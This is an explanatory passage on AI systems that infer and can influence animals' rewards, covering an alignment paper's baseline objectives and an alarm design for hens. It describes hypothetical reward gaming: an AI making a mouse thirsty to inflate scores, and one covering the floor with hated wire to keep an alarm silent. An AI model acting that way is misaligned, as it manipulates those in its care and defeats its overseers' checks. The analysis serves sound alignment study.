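A simple version for hens would connect any new pen to the old one with a door that opens both ways. If the AI's estimate was wrong, the hens could go back, and their choices would improve the next estimate. This design needs extra space, and a dominant hen might block the door. It also can't protect hens from harms they don't notice or from changes to what they want. Hens can only reject the options they are given and can't tell the AI that it has misunderstood the goal, as a person could.

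### Comparing with a baseline

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* compares eight objectives for an AI that can change what someone wants. One scores everything by what the person wants at the end. In the mouse example, this would reward an AI for giving free water all day and then making the mouse thirsty at the end, because every earlier drink would then count three times as much. Another uses what the person wants at the start. This avoids the incentive to ration, but if the mouse arrives thirsty, the AI will keep leading it to water even when it would rather rest.

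The paper itself proposes allowing only policies that every possible reward function rates at least as highly as doing nothing. If the baseline is free access to water, this rules out rationing, since both the thirsty and the satisfied mouse prefer 20 drinks to 10. But doing nothing may be the only policy that passes. For the wolf and the deer, with the open reserve as the baseline, the rule rejects both fences. The paper concludes from small invented examples about people that all eight objectives either encourage undesirable influence or are too cautious.

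Choosing the baseline is harder for captive animals. If the AI does nothing for a caged mouse, the mouse dies of thirst, so even severe rationing would count as an improvement over doing nothing. The baseline would have to be a decent standard of care, which somebody must define before the AI starts. For wild animals, doing nothing is at least a real alternative, although that baseline includes the hunger and predation they already face.

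### Raising an alarm instead of maximizing a total

The most modest use of an inferred reward is to warn a keeper when something may be wrong. The AI would manage feed, light and ventilation within limits people set, and estimate the hens' rewards only to detect sudden changes. It would compare each hen with her own past, which avoids most of the scale problem. If a hen takes the perch less often, the keeper has good reason to check on her, whether she wants it less, is choosing less consistently, or can't reach it.

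If a hen perches on 88 of 100 nights and then on 73 of the next 100, the drop in the inferred difference is about 2.6 times its standard error. That is reasonably strong evidence, but 100 nights is a long time to wait if she has a broken bone. In a flock of 1,000 hens, however, a fall from 88 to 73 percent perching would be obvious after one night, even if some of the hens had influenced each other.

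Many dairy farms already use collars that alert the farmer when a cow moves or chews less than usual. These collars don't estimate rewards, so a fair trial would test whether adding an inferred reward catches problems earlier or causes fewer false alarms. With or without inferred rewards, such alarms would miss long-standing harms, such as the lack of a perch for a flock that has never had one.

The AI also shouldn't be rewarded for keeping the alarm silent. If it were, it could cover the floor with wire that hens hate to sleep on, so nearly all of them would use the perch every night and the alarm would stay silent.
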